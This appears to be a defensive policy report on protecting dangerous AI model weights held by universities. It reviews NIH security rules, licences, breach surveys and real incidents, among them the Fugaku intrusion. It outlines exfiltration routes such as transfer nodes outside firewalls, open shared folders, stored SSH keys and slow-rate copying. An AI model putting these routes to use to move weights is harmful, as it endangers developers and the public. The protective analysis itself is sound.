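NIST SP 800-172 supplements the earlier standard with protections against stronger attackers. It is meant to protect information connected to critical programmes or high-value assets from an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and well-resourced attacker who pursues the same target for a long time. The 2021 edition adds 35 requirements, and a government agency chooses which of them to include in a contract. They include a security operations centre staffed around the clock, regular attempts by testers to break in, and searches for intruders who are already inside. NIST expects some attackers to get in, so the system should also limit the damage they can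 do.

One of these requirements, dual authorisation, would be particularly useful for weights. Two people must approve a critical operation, such as exporting a file, so a single dishonest student could not do it alone. The rule works only if the computer enforces it, because students who can read the file directly can copy it without asking for an export.

NIH does not require its data users to comply with SP 800-172. A developer could require selected parts of it, but a university that is still working through SP 800-171 would need a long time to comply.

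### What NIH asks universities to prove

NIH introduced the current rules in stages. In July 2024, it announced that users of controlled-access data must follow SP 800-171, or an international equivalent if they work outside the United States and cannot use the American standard (NIH, 2024). The rule took effect for human genomic data on 25 January 2025, according to Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*. NIH (2025) then set common standards for all its controlled-access repositories, and since 25 February 2026 the rule has applied to downloads from all of them.

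Universities found the first deadline difficult. COGR, an association of research institutions, reports in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that it asked NIH for more time. NIH refused but said institutions could "deviate" from the standard's controls under some conditions.

NIH also accepts plans in place of finished security work. CASC reported in July 2025 that a security plan and a dated plan of action were enough for a university to hold NIH data. This was still true in March 2026. ABCD Study's *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), which applicants for data from a large study of child brain development must accept, treats institutions with such plans as compliant. If a university neither complies nor has a plan, its researchers may not download the data and must use the analysis tools on the study's platform.

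Universities keep these plans internal, and NIH does not ask to see them. Each institution sets its own timetable, provided there is no "unreasonable delay". NIH also does not intend to require certification under CMMC, the Defense Department's scheme. It therefore cannot tell from a signed statement whether a university has met every requirement or still has dozens left to meet.

NIH's leniency is understandable, because insisting on full compliance in January 2025 might have stopped a great deal of medical research over requirements that many universities would meet a year or two later. But a developer with dangerous weights would be unwise to copy the arrangement unchanged, because a plan to introduce stronger logins doesn't stop someone from using a stolen password in the meantime. The developer should name the requirements that must be in place before the download and accept a plan only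 for the others. It should also read the security plan.

NIH is stricter with the repositories that supply the data:

| | NIH repository | University that downloads the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | SP 800-53, moderate baseline, from which NIST derived SP 800-171 | SP 800-171 |
| Evidence | Independent review, with documents for the government | Statement by the investigator and a signing official |
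| If it cannot meet the standard in time | Closes access to the data or moves them to a compliant repository | Writes a plan of action and carries on |
| Records | Detailed logs of logins and downloads, which NIH can request | The university's own logs |

The difference in standards comes from NIH's separate rules for repositories (NIH, 2024). A repository must also show that it holds its users to SP 800-171, but NIH accepts a copy of the template agreement with the relevant passages highlighted as evidence. This shows that the contract includes the requirement, but not whether any university's computers meet it.

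In *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, Falvella (2026), NIH's chief information officer, describes the aim as protecting data to the same standard wherever they are held. She also calls research institutions "softer targets" than hospitals or government agencies, because until recently most did not have to follow specific security standards. If she is right, NIH requires independent review of the better-protected copy of the data but trusts that the more exposed copy is secure without such a review.

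The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. Until NIH does so, a university's record of holding NIH data is weak evidence that it could protect weights. Self-attestation does make a named official responsible, and the university can face compliance action if a signed statement is misleading. It probably also prompts many universities to find out where their sensitive data are. But the developer would have to find out for itself how well the system works.

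### The December 2025 proposal

In December 2025 NIH proposed to require controlled access for much more data. The draft in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, lists 11 types of human data that institutions must protect, including genomic data, health records, precise locations and images of the head. Researchers could share these types openly only with participants' explicit consent and an institutional review, or where a law or international agreement provides for it. Repositories outside NIH's system could hold the data if they review requests, verify identities, restrict access from countries of concern and meet the security standard SP 800-171 "or equivalent".

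The draft would also cover data that universities produce themselves. NIH's security standard currently applies to people who download data from its repositories, but not to those who generate it. A lab that downloads a thousand genomes has to follow SP 800-171, but the lab that sequenced them can keep them under its ordinary rules. Under the draft, institutions doing NIH-supported research would have to protect the listed types of data throughout the "data lifecycle", whether or not they share the data through a repository.

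The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents 69 leading US research universities, objected that NIH's proposal would restrict an unprecedented amount of data without matching the controls to the risks, and that the costs would fall hardest on smaller institutions. It also asked NIH to define terms such as "data lifecycle" and "equivalent security standards". Quoting the University of Pittsburgh, it warned that software for clinical research and patient records was never designed for SP 800-171, and that compliance might be "technically impossible, not merely expensive" if the policy covers those systems.

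AAU's complaint about vague terms is strong, because a university cannot honestly promise to meet an undefined equivalent. Its other objections matter less for weights, because they concern a huge range of data in systems that hospitals cannot easily replace. A vetted-access tier would involve only a few files, and the lab could choose a suitable computer before downloading them.

The comment period closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH has not yet adopted the policy. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School still described it as under consideration in its *Immediate* list of regulatory changes.

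Even if NIH adopts the policy, it will do little to protect data on dangerous pathogens, because it covers only human data. The accompanying revisions would also remove non-human genomes from NIH's genomic sharing policy. A model trained on viral genomes could be far more dangerous than one trained on human genomes, but these rules would not restrict it.

### Licences written for model weights

Developers have used research licences for weights since at least 2019, when OpenAI shared the largest version of its language model GPT-2 with four research organisations, including Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin, under non-commercial agreements. Those agreements had to protect the weights for only a few months, because OpenAI published the full model that November.

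Meta used research licences for two larger language models, OPT-175B in 2022 and the first LLaMA in 2023. It reviewed each application and limited approved researchers to non-commercial work. The licences dealt mainly with how researchers could use the models, and much less with how they should store them. LLaMA appeared on file-sharing networks about a week after Meta announced it. A storage clause might not have prevented this, since anyone willing to break a rule against sharing would probably break a rule about storage too. Preventing recipients from copying the file would have made Meta less dependent on their honesty.

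PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats some models much like data. It hosts language models that were trained on hospital records and might reveal details about patients. Users complete a training course and sign an agreement not to share access and to take reasonable care of physical and electronic security. After a leak, lawyers could argue over whether a user had taken "reasonable care", but the phrase does not specify which security measures a computing centre should install.

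Google's terms for AlphaFold 3, described earlier, show how much a developer can do by controlling only who receives the weights. There is still no standard licence for managed access to biological tools, so a developer who wants security terms has to write them.

### Models trained on controlled data

NIH has some of the most specific security rules for model weights, although it wrote them to protect genomic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may continue to develop such models if NIH has approved the use. They may share the models only with collaborators NIH has approved, and may not keep them after the project closes. A lab that needs a model for longer can apply to renew the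 project.

The restrictions exist because a generative model can memorise parts of its training data, which someone with the model may be able to extract. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) called the restrictions a temporary pause and asked how researchers might share models without leaking the data. The restrictions apply until NIH issues further guidance.

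NIH also expects universities to protect all derived data under SP 800-171. Together, these rules mean that a lab that fine-tunes a generative model on NIH's controlled genomes should already keep the weights on a compliant system, withhold them from unapproved colleagues and delete them when the project ends. Some universities must therefore have experience treating weights as restricted material, though nobody outside the university checks how well they do it.

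NIH restricts a model based on the data used to train it, whereas a vetted-access tier would restrict a model based on what it can do. NIH would therefore restrict a harmless model trained on controlled-access genomes, but not a model that can design dangerous viruses if its makers trained it only on public sequences.

### What a weights agreement would have to add

Suppose the hypothetical lab had signed NIH's terms, with "weights" in place of "data". On paper, the terms would cover every copy the lab made. The student's laptop, the lab workstation, the cloud backup and the cluster would all need to meet SP 800-171. The fine-tuned versions would count as derivatives, and the lab would have to delete every copy, including those, when the project closed. A lab that followed these terms would be much safer than the one that only clicked on a download link.

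However, NIH's terms would not limit how much an authorised user could take out of the system. SP 800-171 requires a university to control where protected information flows, but it does not cap the volume. Data agreements have little use for a cap because they exist to let researchers download the files and work on them freely. A weights agreement would need to limit how much data can leave the system for a large model, and require a machine with no network connection for a small one. It should also specify who monitors the limit and what happens when a researcher reaches it.

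The agreement would also need a fuller definition of a derived copy. Fine-tuned and compressed versions clearly belong in it. So do adapters, small files that hold only the changes from fine-tuning, because a thief who already has the original model could use one to remove its safeguards. Distillation, where a lab trains a new model on the restricted model's outputs, is a harder case. The new model contains none of the original weights but may have learned some of the dangerous skills. Unless the agreement mentions distillation, the lab could reasonably believe it was allowed to publish the new model.

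If the definition is too broad, though, a doctoral student will need permission for every graph. NIH has a similar problem with summary results, such as how common a genetic variant is in a group of patients, and says it may issue guidance on which of these results normally need no controls. A weights agreement could likewise list what researchers may publish freely, such as test scores and short samples of harmless output.

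Misuse of a model is also harder to detect than misuse of a dataset. A researcher who uses patient data for an unapproved purpose will often want to publish the findings, and NIH may then notice. Someone who asks a local model how to make a virus more transmissible has no reason to publish anything. SP 800-171 requires logs of system activity, but these need not include the questions users ask a model. The developer could require the lab to record those questions and let someone outside the lab review a sample. Researchers who test safeguards would ask alarming questions every day, so the reviewer would need to know the project well.

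NIH's terms don't limit the number of users, and NIH does not vet the students who do most of the work. A weights agreement could name every person with access, including the cluster's administrators, and require the developer's consent to each addition. Although this would be a nuisance in a department where new students arrive every autumn, it would cost little money.

Some of NIH's terms would suit weights with little change. The 12-month approval would give both sides a regular date to review whether the model still needs protection, and the 24-hour notice would let a developer warn other recipients that someone is stealing copies. The developer could add a right to inspect the system, or ask for an outside tester's report before each renewal.

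These agreements would not cover a model that the university trained itself, because no outside developer would set the terms. A lab that built its own version of the restricted model could keep the weights on any computer, unless its funder or the university had a rule against it.

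## How often university networks are broken into

An agreement binds only the people who sign it, so a developer also needs to know how often outsiders break into university networks. The best recent figures come from the UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Home Office, 2026). In this telephone survey, 98% of higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of businesses.

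The 98% includes universities that noticed only failed attacks, so it is not a rate of break-ins. A university that noticed one phishing email (a fake message meant to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file) can count towards the 98% even if nobody fell for it. Interviewers also reached only 49 institutions, between August and December 2025, so 48 answered yes and one answered no.

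### Attempts and break-ins

The survey also asked what kinds of attack each organisation had identified. The percentages below cover only the 1,026 businesses and 77 colleges and universities that reported at least one attack. The survey combines colleges with universities because it reached few colleges.

| Type of breach or attack | Colleges and universities | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 96% | 88% |
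| Impersonation of the organisation or its staff | 79% | 28% |
| Malicious software other than ransomware | 51% | 16% |
| Denial of service (flooding a system with traffic) | 49% | 6% |
| Unauthorised access to files or networks by staff | 29% | 2% |
| Unauthorised access by students | 23% | 0% |
| Unauthorised access by outsiders | 17% | 2% |
| Ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) | 14% | 3% |

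Of these, access by outsiders is the closest to a break-in. The 17% represents 13 institutions, or about 16% of all 82 colleges and universities in the survey. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 9% to 25%. The equivalent rate for businesses is just under 1%. Colleges and universities reported unauthorised access by their own staff and students even more often, which supports RAND's concern about insiders.

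The comparison with businesses is somewhat unfair, because most businesses are tiny and a university has thousands of users. DSIT and the Home Office found that 69% of large businesses and 65% of medium ones had identified a breach or attack, which is much closer to the universities' 98%. Universities also look harder for intruders, and organisations that don't look can miss them. Nearly all universities (96%) use security monitoring tools, compared with 32% of businesses, and 84% hire or assign testers to try to break in, compared with 13%.

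British universities are ahead of the average business on most of the basic controls in the survey, including two-factor authentication (which requires more than a password to log in), so they don't seem especially careless. The large exception is that only 20% of universities block access from personal devices, compared with 66% of businesses. Old accounts are another weakness. One university told interviewers that it had closed about 150,000 inactive alumni accounts after attackers used some of them. Another respondent's team had shrunk from five people to one, leaving nobody to install security updates promptly.

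Universities may also struggle to respond once an attack begins. In the *State of Ransomware in Education Report 2026*, a survey by the security vendor Sophos, 53% of higher education victims said they lacked the skills to detect and stop the attack in time, compared with 35% of victims across all sectors.

A university's annual chance of losing a model's weights is lower than its 16% annual chance of a break-in, since most intruders never reach most systems. The earlier example of 20 universities assumed that each had a 2% annual chance of losing the weights, which would be about right if one break-in in eight reached them. Nobody has measured the real proportion, but individual cases give some idea of how far intruders get.

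### Stolen accounts at the Technical University of Denmark

On 2 October 2026, the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) announced that intruders had taken over several users' accounts. The intruders used the accounts to enter DTUBasen, the university's identity and access management system, and downloaded a large amount of data. According to Cybernews' *Major Danish university hacked, 200,000 people potentially exposed*, the system holds records on about 40,000 active users and 160,000 former ones, some dating back to 2003.

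DTU contained the attack that morning, according to B.T.'s *200.000 kan være berørt af hackerangreb mod dansk universitet* (2026). Early reports did not explain how the intruders got the accounts or how long they had been inside. DTU did not yet know exactly which records the intruders had taken. The university works with the Danish armed forces on drone technology, but saw no sign that the attack was connected to this work.

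Intruders had reached a similar system at DTU in August 2022. The university's director said in Ekstra Bladet's *DTU ramt af hackerangreb* that they briefly got through the firewall and into a central system for managing access rights. He said they went no further and that the research data were on other servers. CFCS, Denmark's cybersecurity authority, also describes the intrusion as limited.

DTU nevertheless made 25,000 users change their passwords, and DTU (2023) reported that the university then tightened control of access to its systems and networks. Four years later, attackers needed only a few stolen accounts to reach the identity system. The second attack shows that a university can work to improve its security after a serious warning and still lose data from one of its most important systems. The earlier improvements may still have been useful, since the two attacks may have exploited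 quite different weaknesses.

Jens Myrup Pedersen, a cybersecurity professor at Aarhus University, partly blames ageing technology. His impression, reported in B.T.'s *Professor* (2026), is that several universities run older systems that are less secure than one would expect in 2026. Installing a new server for the weights avoids some of this problem, but not if people log in to it through the old systems.

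### A test system in Copenhagen

On 23 October, three weeks after DTU's announcement, the University of Copenhagen disclosed that intruders had broken into one of its test environments, where staff typically try out software changes before using them in the real system. The university had detected the intrusion three days earlier. According to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack on University of Copenhagen exposes data of 525,000 people* (2026), the intruders obtained data on about 525,000 people, including their national identity numbers. The university found no indication that the intruders had reached the systems that support its daily operations.

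The test system held real people's data, so that distinction is less reassuring than it sounds. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology similarly reported that criminals who attacked one of its suppliers had taken a file of 77,573 names and email addresses from a test environment. The smaller version of the model on the hypothetical lab's workstation poses the same danger.

The Copenhagen intruders also obtained the PIN codes for about 20,000 staff and student ID cards. The university restricted access to selected campus locations on the evening of 23 October, and kept quiet about the PINs until it had replaced them.

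A network break-in could weaken the security of the isolated room that would suit a small biology model. The computer in that room has no network connection, but the door lock may depend on a card system that does. A thief would normally still need a card and would have to come to the campus, which most criminals would rather not do. A lab can avoid relying on the card system by installing an inexpensive separate lock whose codes or keys are not in any university database.

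### Ransomware at Vanderbilt

The attack on Vanderbilt University on 9 November 2026 was more disruptive. The university asked everyone on campus to shut down university devices and disconnect from the wifi, and warned that the incident might also affect cloud services (*Nov. 9*, 2026). The notice did not explain how the attackers got in.

Lochan reports in *Faculty members adapt to cyberattack effects, cite lack of clarity* that James Bisbee, a political scientist, noticed the effects of the attack at about 8:29 a.m., three hours before the university announced it. They appeared on both his laptop and his desktop, which the university's IT department managed, and in his Dropbox files. The attackers must have entered earlier, but the date is not public. The university later told staff that files in OneDrive, its Microsoft cloud storage, would be unavailable until December.

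A ransomware gang called BYOD claimed responsibility for the attack on Vanderbilt University. It told the university, "We have your entire estate and research data," according to Cybernews' *Vanderbilt University cyberattack hits campus devices, systems*. The gang also claimed to have over a million social security numbers and full control of the university's domain controller, a server that checks logins across a Windows network. These claims come only from the attackers, and on the day of the attack Vanderbilt had not verified any theft of personal information, according to Hindustan Times' *Vanderbilt University tells students to disconnect devices after ransomware gang claims theft*.

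Gangs have a reason to exaggerate, since they want the victim to pay, but the disruption is well documented. Users saw ransom messages on university computers and found files they could no longer open. Attackers who can do this to many centrally managed machines probably have considerable control over the network, so the claim about the domain controller is plausible. The claim about research data is harder to judge, because attackers can lock files without copying them.

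Ransomware gangs often copy whatever they can find and publish it if the victim refuses to pay, so a gang with no interest in AI could put a dangerous model on the open internet without knowing what it was. This is most likely with a small model, which would add little to the size of a large theft, but a gang with enough time could take a large one too.

The attack also shows why researchers keep extra copies. One Vanderbilt researcher turned to personal backups after losing access to work on the university's systems. An agreement covering model weights would forbid such backups of the model, and the lab should accept that because the developer can send the original file again. But nobody else has the lab's fine-tuned versions, so the lab needs either an approved backup of them or a record of how to train them again.

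### Phone calls to staff in the United States

Attackers can also get in by deceiving people. Harvard University discovered on 18 November 2025 that someone had entered the systems of its alumni and fundraising office after a telephone phishing attack. The systems held contact details, donation records and other biographical information. Harvard said they did not generally contain passwords or Social Security numbers. It did not say how long the intruder had been inside before it found out.

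The University of Pennsylvania had confirmed a similar breach earlier that month. According to TechRadar's *Over 525,000 hit in massive University of Copenhagen data breach*, attackers tricked an employee into sharing a single sign-on account, which uses one login for many services. The account gave them access to the university's virtual private network (a protected connection into the campus network), its SharePoint files and several databases. TechRadar does not give a source for this list of systems, so it may come from the attackers.

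Two-factor authentication does not fully protect against these calls, although 98% of the British universities use it somewhere. A convincing caller can persuade an employee to read out a code or approve a login on their phone. The hardware security keys that RAND requires at SL2 offer much better protection because they will not respond to a fake login page. A lab of eight could buy two keys per person for a few hundred dollars in total, which would be among the best uses of its security budget.

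Large thefts can start with an outside service rather than a university's own staff. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Copenhagen University Breach Compromises Data on Half a Million People*, the biggest education breach of 2026 involved Canvas, a teaching platform that many universities use. A criminal group called ShinyHunters obtained about 275 million records from more than 8,000 institutions. The same group claimed a June 2026 attack on the University of Nottingham, which exposed data on around 450,000 current and former students, according to ITPro's *Nottingham University cyber attack*.

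### How long intruders stay

The announcements from DTU, Copenhagen, Vanderbilt and Harvard gave the date of discovery or disclosure, but the date of entry matters more for weights. Columbia is one of the few universities to have established both dates. INCIBE's *Data breach at Columbia University affects nearly 870,000 people* (2025) puts the entry at around 16 May 2025. The university began investigating after a system outage on 24 June, so the intruder had at least 39 days.

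Thirty-nine days is long enough to copy even the trillion-parameter model slowly. If a thief sends out only one megabyte per second to avoid attracting attention, the 2-gigabyte biology model would take 33 minutes to copy. The trillion-parameter model, at 2 terabytes, would take 23 days, or about six days after compression. A university that detects intruders within a day has a reasonable chance of stopping the theft of a large model, but it will probably not stop the theft of a small one unless it blocks the transfer automatically.

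Quick action sometimes helps. Eindhoven University of Technology, in the Netherlands, shut down its whole network during the night when it noticed an attack. The Record reported that the university had found no sign of stolen data at that point. The shutdown also disabled email, wifi and the canteen cash registers, and few administrators would want to cause that much disruption over a single suspicious login. Keeping the weights on a separate machine makes the decision easier, because staff can disconnect it without interrupting other services.

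After a break-in, a university may not be able to tell what was copied. TU Dresden (2025) announced that intruders had downloaded data from its psychology faculty's file servers, which held research data and administrative files. It could not identify in detail which data they had taken. If model weights had been on such a server, the developer would have to assume they had been stolen. Detailed logs, stored on another system where an intruder cannot delete them, would let the university rule out theft of the weights in some cases.

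### From the staff directory to the weights

Most of these breaches affected administrative systems, but they can also matter for a model on a research cluster because many universities use the same accounts for both. When a student logs in to a cluster, the cluster may check her password and group memberships against a central directory. The lab's project folder then opens for anyone the directory lists as a member of the lab.

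An intruder who can read the directory learns who works in the lab and whom to target. If they can also change it, they can reset the student's password or add another account to the lab's group without tricking anybody. The cluster will then treat them as an authorized user and open the folder, even if the disk is encrypted.

Aalborg University, also in Denmark, described an intrusion of this kind in *IT criminals had access to a few users' sensitive information*. The university reported that the intruders had access to a directory of about 30,000 users. It held password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that attackers can sometimes unscramble, and some users' mobile numbers for two-factor authentication. The university concluded that the intruders wanted to get into its other IT systems rather than obtain personal data.

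How far a breach of the campus directory spreads depends on the research system's design. A cluster that accepts campus passwords with no further check is exposed. One that also requires a hardware key registered in person is much safer, as long as the campus helpdesk cannot replace the key over the phone. An isolated workstation with its own accounts would not be affected. Research systems can also be broken into without a directory breach. In 2020, intruders used stolen researcher accounts to enter several European supercomputers.

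### Theft linked to governments

The Australian National University published an unusually detailed account of a breach that began in November 2018. The attackers emailed a senior member of staff, and previewing the message was enough to run malicious code that stole a password. They then moved through the network to the systems holding staff, student and financial records. The university found traces of them in April 2019, during a search for intruders, and confirmed the breach in May, about six months after it began.

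The university did not name the attackers, although their skill led many people to suspect a government. It first feared that they had copied up to 19 years of records on about 200,000 people. It later concluded that they had taken much less, but could not say exactly how much. It found no evidence that they had taken research.

In 2018, the US Justice Department charged nine Iranians with hacking 320 universities in 22 countries to steal research, partly on behalf of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The hackers allegedly wrote to professors, pretending to be colleagues interested in their articles, and sent them to fake university login pages. They allegedly broke into about 8,000 accounts this way. According to the indictment, they stole over 31 terabytes in total, including material from companies and government agencies. That is about 15 times the size of the trillion-parameter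 model. The nine have not stood trial.

A second indictment, from 2021, is more relevant to the biology model. It accused four Chinese nationals, including state security officers, of breaking into companies, universities and government bodies between 2011 and 2018. At universities and research institutes, they allegedly sought research on infectious diseases, including Ebola, Marburg and tularemia. China denied the accusation. If the accusation is true, at least one government has thought pathogen research worth stealing, and a model trained on data about such pathogens could easily attract the same interest.

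Both indictments describe campaigns that ended years ago, and they don't show how often states succeed today. But the Iranian case suggests that a state can steal from many universities without an elaborate operation. RAND's OC2 attackers could make a fake login page. A developer should not assume that a lab is safe from governments just because it is too minor a target for their best teams.

### Why the public record is incomplete

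The break-ins that become public are mostly thefts of personal data, partly because the law requires universities to report those. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator of a serious breach, and US states require organisations to notify the people affected. Universities have no comparable general duty to report the theft of research files or model weights. If only a model were stolen, a university might tell nobody except the developer, and then only if its contract required it.

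Reporting requirements also distort comparisons between sectors. A hospital or university that holds records on hundreds of thousands of people must report many incidents that a manufacturer could keep to itself. Collections of known incidents, such as the annual breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon, show how attackers get in, but they can't be used to calculate a breach rate because nobody knows how many organisations could have appeared in them.

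The British survey's breach rate for universities overstates the risk to a typical campus computer, because the survey counts a university as breached if an outsider gets into any of its tens of thousands of accounts or hundreds of systems. A secure enclave with eight users, its own accounts and few connections offers far fewer ways in. Neither the survey nor the announcements separate enclaves from the rest of the campus, so they don't show how often well-run enclaves are breached.

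A developer has good reason to refuse a lab that would keep dangerous weights on ordinary campus systems, because criminal groups regularly break into those systems, sometimes with nothing more than a stolen password. If a lab has an enclave, the developer should, before deciding, ask for the enclave's own incident history and a list of everyone who can create an account on it or reset a password, including campus helpdesk staff.

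## Why shared research clusters are hard to secure

A trillion-parameter model will not run on one workstation, and even a much smaller model is quicker to fine-tune on several machines. A lab would therefore probably put its weights on the university's research cluster, a set of linked computers that hundreds or thousands of researchers share. Sharing makes the cluster affordable, but it also lets strangers run programs on the same equipment as the model.

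Most clusters have the same five parts, and the doctoral student in the hypothetical lab would use all of them. She connects from her laptop to a login node, a computer she shares with everyone else who is logged in. She prepares an experiment there and submits it to the scheduler, a program that queues jobs and decides which machines run each one. When her turn comes, the job starts on one or more compute nodes, the machines that do the calculations. It reads the weights from a shared file system, which every node can reach, and writes its results back there. She moves large files in or out through a data-transfer node, which has a fast connection to other institutions.

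### Login nodes and stored keys

On a login node, each user has a separate account, and the Linux operating system stops one account from reading another's private files or memory. This works well until somebody finds a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator, and such flaws turn up regularly. On most servers, an attacker would have to get in before trying to exploit one, but a cluster is designed to let thousands of people run whatever code they like, so an attacker can try with a single stolen account.

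Many users log in through SSH, the standard tool for encrypted remote logins, with a pair of keys instead of a password. The public key goes on the cluster, and the private key should stay on the user's own computer. A passphrase can protect the private key, but without one, anyone who has the file can log in as its owner.

People who work on several clusters often store a private key on one of them to move files directly to another. An intruder on the first cluster can then log in to the second as a legitimate user. Even if the second cluster's own security is excellent, its staff cannot control how well the first cluster protects the key.

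The Cyber Post describes two attacks from 2020 that the security team at EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, had analysed. In both, the attackers used stolen SSH credentials to move from machine to machine and mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The victims were in Europe, China and the United States. In one case the mining ran only at night, probably so that nobody would notice the load.

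ARCHER, then one of Britain's most powerful academic supercomputers, went offline in May 2020 after an attack on its login nodes. Dissent (2020), in *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER’s login nodes exploited in cyber-attack*, relays a report from The Register that the operators had to replace every user's password and SSH keys. Several university clusters in Germany closed the same week, so the problem extended beyond national machines.

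### What separates one job from another

The scheduler runs each job under the account of the person who submitted it. Some centres give each job its own nodes. Others run several users' jobs on one node to keep expensive processors busy, and rely on Linux to keep each job within its own share of memory. On these shared nodes, only the operating system separates the model from other users' programs.

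Giving a job a whole node is safer than having it share one, but the next user may find temporary files that the job left on the node's disk. These could include the weights, if the job copied them there to save time and the centre doesn't wipe the node between jobs. Most centres do some cleaning, and a developer could reasonably ask a centre how much it does.

The scheduler is a valuable target because it can start programs as any user. Many centres also let every user see the whole queue, including the names of other people's jobs, so an intruder who spots a job called "pathogen-finetune" may learn whose account to steal next. Centres can hide other people's jobs with a simple change of settings.

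A fast internal network connects a cluster's nodes. Centres usually leave its traffic unencrypted, because encryption would slow down calculations that run across many machines, and they treat everything inside the cluster as trusted. This is sensible for weather simulations, but it lets an intruder who takes over one node reach the others more easily.

### Shared folders

File permissions control who can open the weights. Each file has separate settings for its owner, its group and everybody else on the cluster. The lab's project folder is normally open only to the lab's group. When a collaborator in another department can't open a file, the quickest fix is to open the folder to everybody, and people often forget to close it again. Thousands of users can then read the weights without breaking in. Centres can search for such folders automatically, but a strict ban would annoy some users who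 share data this way deliberately.

Administrators can read every file, regardless of its permissions. In many clusters, an intruder who gains administrator rights on one compute node may also be able to open any project folder, because the storage servers rely on the node to identify the user requesting a file.

A stray copy of the weights would also be hard to find by its size. RIKEN (2025), Japan's national research institute, lists an initial allowance of 5 tebibytes in the main data areas of its supercomputer Fugaku, enough for five copies of a 1.05-terabyte model without a request for more space. Anyone looking for copies has to compare the contents of files, which takes far longer than listing the large ones, and fine-tuned versions won't match the original exactly.

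### Software that users install

Researchers install much of their own software, because a central team could not keep up with thousands of packages. They usually install it in their own folders, without administrator rights, so a bad package can't easily damage the whole cluster. But a package runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so if a student can read the weights, any program she installs can read them too, including a malicious package with a name similar to a popular one. Victims got the compromised PyTorch dependency that RAND cites through an ordinary installation.

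Containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, are popular on clusters because they make experiments easier to repeat. They do little to protect model weights, since a container needs access to the weights to use them. Allowing only approved packages would be safer, but students who need a new tool would have to wait for someone to review it.

### Fast links outside the campus firewall

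A campus firewall inspects traffic and blocks connections that break its rules. It handles thousands of small connections well but can badly slow a single huge transfer. Many universities therefore place their data-transfer nodes outside the main firewall, in a separate part of the network called a Science DMZ. The US Energy Department's research network promoted this design. Simple filters there limit which outside addresses can connect and which services they can reach.

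The transfer node in a well-run Science DMZ runs very little software, so there is less to attack than on an office computer. But the node also gives anyone with a valid account the fastest way to send data out of the university. Large transfers are normal there, so a thief who sent a terabyte from a physics group's transfer node would stand out much less than one who sent it from the contracts office.

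Compute nodes may offer another way to get weights out of the cluster. Some centres let jobs connect directly to the internet to download data and packages. At those centres, a limit on the transfer node alone won't stop someone who can submit a job.

### The break-in at Fugaku

Fugaku, in Kobe, was once the world's fastest supercomputer and is still in the top ten. In November 2026, intruders used a public web dashboard showing the machine's operating status to reach the internal network from which staff run it, then tampered with several servers, according to 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a Japanese news report on RIKEN's first notice. RIKEN has not said which software flaw they used.

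RIKEN's timeline is unusually detailed:

| Time in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | Intruders enter through the dashboard |
| 12 | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor notice suspicious traffic |
| 13, 4:33 p.m. | They confirm the intrusion |
| 13, 10:07 p.m. | RIKEN isolates the system that the intruders used to get in |
| 14, 4:30 a.m. | RIKEN stops Fugaku and cuts off outside access |
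| 14, 8:20 p.m. | RIKEN replaces the management keys |
| 15, 10:51 a.m. | RIKEN informs the institutions in Japan's shared computing network |
| 15, 4:18 p.m. | RIKEN informs users, stops all jobs and cancels everyone's login keys |

TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack* says RIKEN took the machine offline immediately, but the timeline puts the shutdown about 12 hours after confirmation. Detecting the traffic within about two days was fast compared with the university breaches above. The 12-hour delay is harder to defend, although shutting down a 158,976-node machine interrupts a lot of research, and staff would want to be certain first.

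The intruders took names, email addresses and user IDs. When RIKEN went through its logs again, partly with AI tools, it found that the intruders had also reached users' postal addresses, telephone numbers and affiliations, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026), which reports on RIKEN's second notice. RIKEN is treating the details of all 4,222 Fugaku users as leaked. A developer whose weights were on such a system should therefore be slow to accept a reassuring first report.

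According to the same notice, users had stored 430 private keys and similar credentials on Fugaku for logging in to other supercomputers and cloud services. Of these, 233 had no passphrase. The intruders had already tried some of the credentials on outside systems, though RIKEN hasn't said which systems or whether they got in. RIKEN could cancel the keys that opened Fugaku, but only the users or the other institutions could cancel the credentials for outside systems. The users heard about the theft two days after RIKEN confirmed the intrusion.

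On 14 November, RIKEN learned that the intruders had also taken a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers. Of everything they took, this key would be the greatest threat to stored model weights, because permissions on a project folder do not stop an administrator. Jiji Press's *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026) reports that some stored research data may also have leaked. RIKEN says it has no concrete evidence that research results got out, but this does not rule out a leak.

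The break-in also affected Rikyu, a new supercomputer for AI research with 1,600 graphics processors, which had started full operation a month earlier. Its 375 users were registered in the same authentication system as Fugaku's, so the intruders may have their names and email addresses too. A university that connects a new AI cluster to its old login system exposes the cluster to that system's weaknesses.

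### Intruders who wanted computing power

In May 2026, attackers broke into Lengau, a cluster at South Africa's national computing centre, and installed mining software. Lengau is a legacy system, and universities have many like it. A cluster costs millions, so researchers keep using it for years after its makers stop updating it.

In 2020 and again at Lengau, attackers mining cryptocurrency gained enough access to run their own programs on the machines. Such attackers want processors and electricity that someone else pays for, and they may never look at the files. But a thief looking for weights would need little more than the same access and a way into the right account.

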